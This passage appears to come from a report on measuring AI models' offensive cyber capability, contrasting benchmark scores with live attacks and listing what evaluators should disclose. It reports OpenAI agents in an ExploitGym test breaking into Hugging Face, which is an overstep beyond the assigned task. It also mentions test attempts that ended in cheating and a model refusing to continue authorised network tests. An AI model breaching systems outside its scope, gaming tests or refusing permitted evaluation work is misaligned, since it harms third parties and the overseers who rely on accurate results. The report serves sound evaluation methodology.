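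The clearest evidence of attacks on live systems came from tests that went wrong. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to be working on ExploitGym. Their attack showed that a group of agents could compromise at least one real company, but an ExploitGym score measures only whether an agent exploited its assigned flaw. The attack also can't be compared with results from a range where an agent works alone.

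Counts of reported attacks are less directly related to test scores. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The increase could come from more capable models, better detection, or a greater willingness to report attacks. The count also doesn't show which models the attackers used, or whether they used AI for more than writing a convincing email.

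A more useful study would give several models with known benchmark scores the same live code, scaffold and budget, and have experts check every finding without knowing which model produced it. For attacks, a company could authorise the same comparison on its own network, as AISI did on a staging copy of its research platform. If the models ranked in the same order on the live system as on a benchmark, that would be some evidence that the benchmark predicts real performance.

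### What a report should state

Two scores are comparable only if readers can check that the conditions were similar. At a minimum, an evaluator should publish:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the developer's safeguards were on
- the version of the test, what the agent was told, where it started, and whether it had internet access
- the scaffold, the tools, and the limits on tokens, actions and time
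- what the verifier accepted, and whether partial progress earned credit
- which defences were active, and whether anyone responded to alerts
- the number of tasks, attempts and successes, with an interval and the rule for combining repeated attempts
- the number of attempts that ended in cheating, refusal or a technical fault, and how each affected the score
- a human time, or other evidence that the task has a solution, if either exists

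OpenAI says that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the figures it published at launch. A reader who compares two models using scores from different documents may mistake an update to the older model, or a change to the test, for a difference between the models.

Excluded attempts can affect a score more than any other item on the list. Liu and colleagues left out 12 network attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. The tests without hints had 24 attempts, three at each of eight networks. If all 12 refusals came from those tests, half the attempts were excluded, and counting them as failures would cut the model's score from 15.0% to about 7.5%.

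These details fit in a few sentences. For AgentCyberRange's web applications, an evaluator could write: "GPT-5.5, running in Codex with internet access, made three attempts at each of 15 applications. It was given only each application's address and had up to 150 actions and two hours per attempt. Out of 110 listed flaws, it found 31 at least once and 5 every time, for an average of 16.1% per attempt." If the evaluator also gave the model's exact version and safeguard settings, another team could repeat the test and tell whether its own higher score was due to something other than chance.
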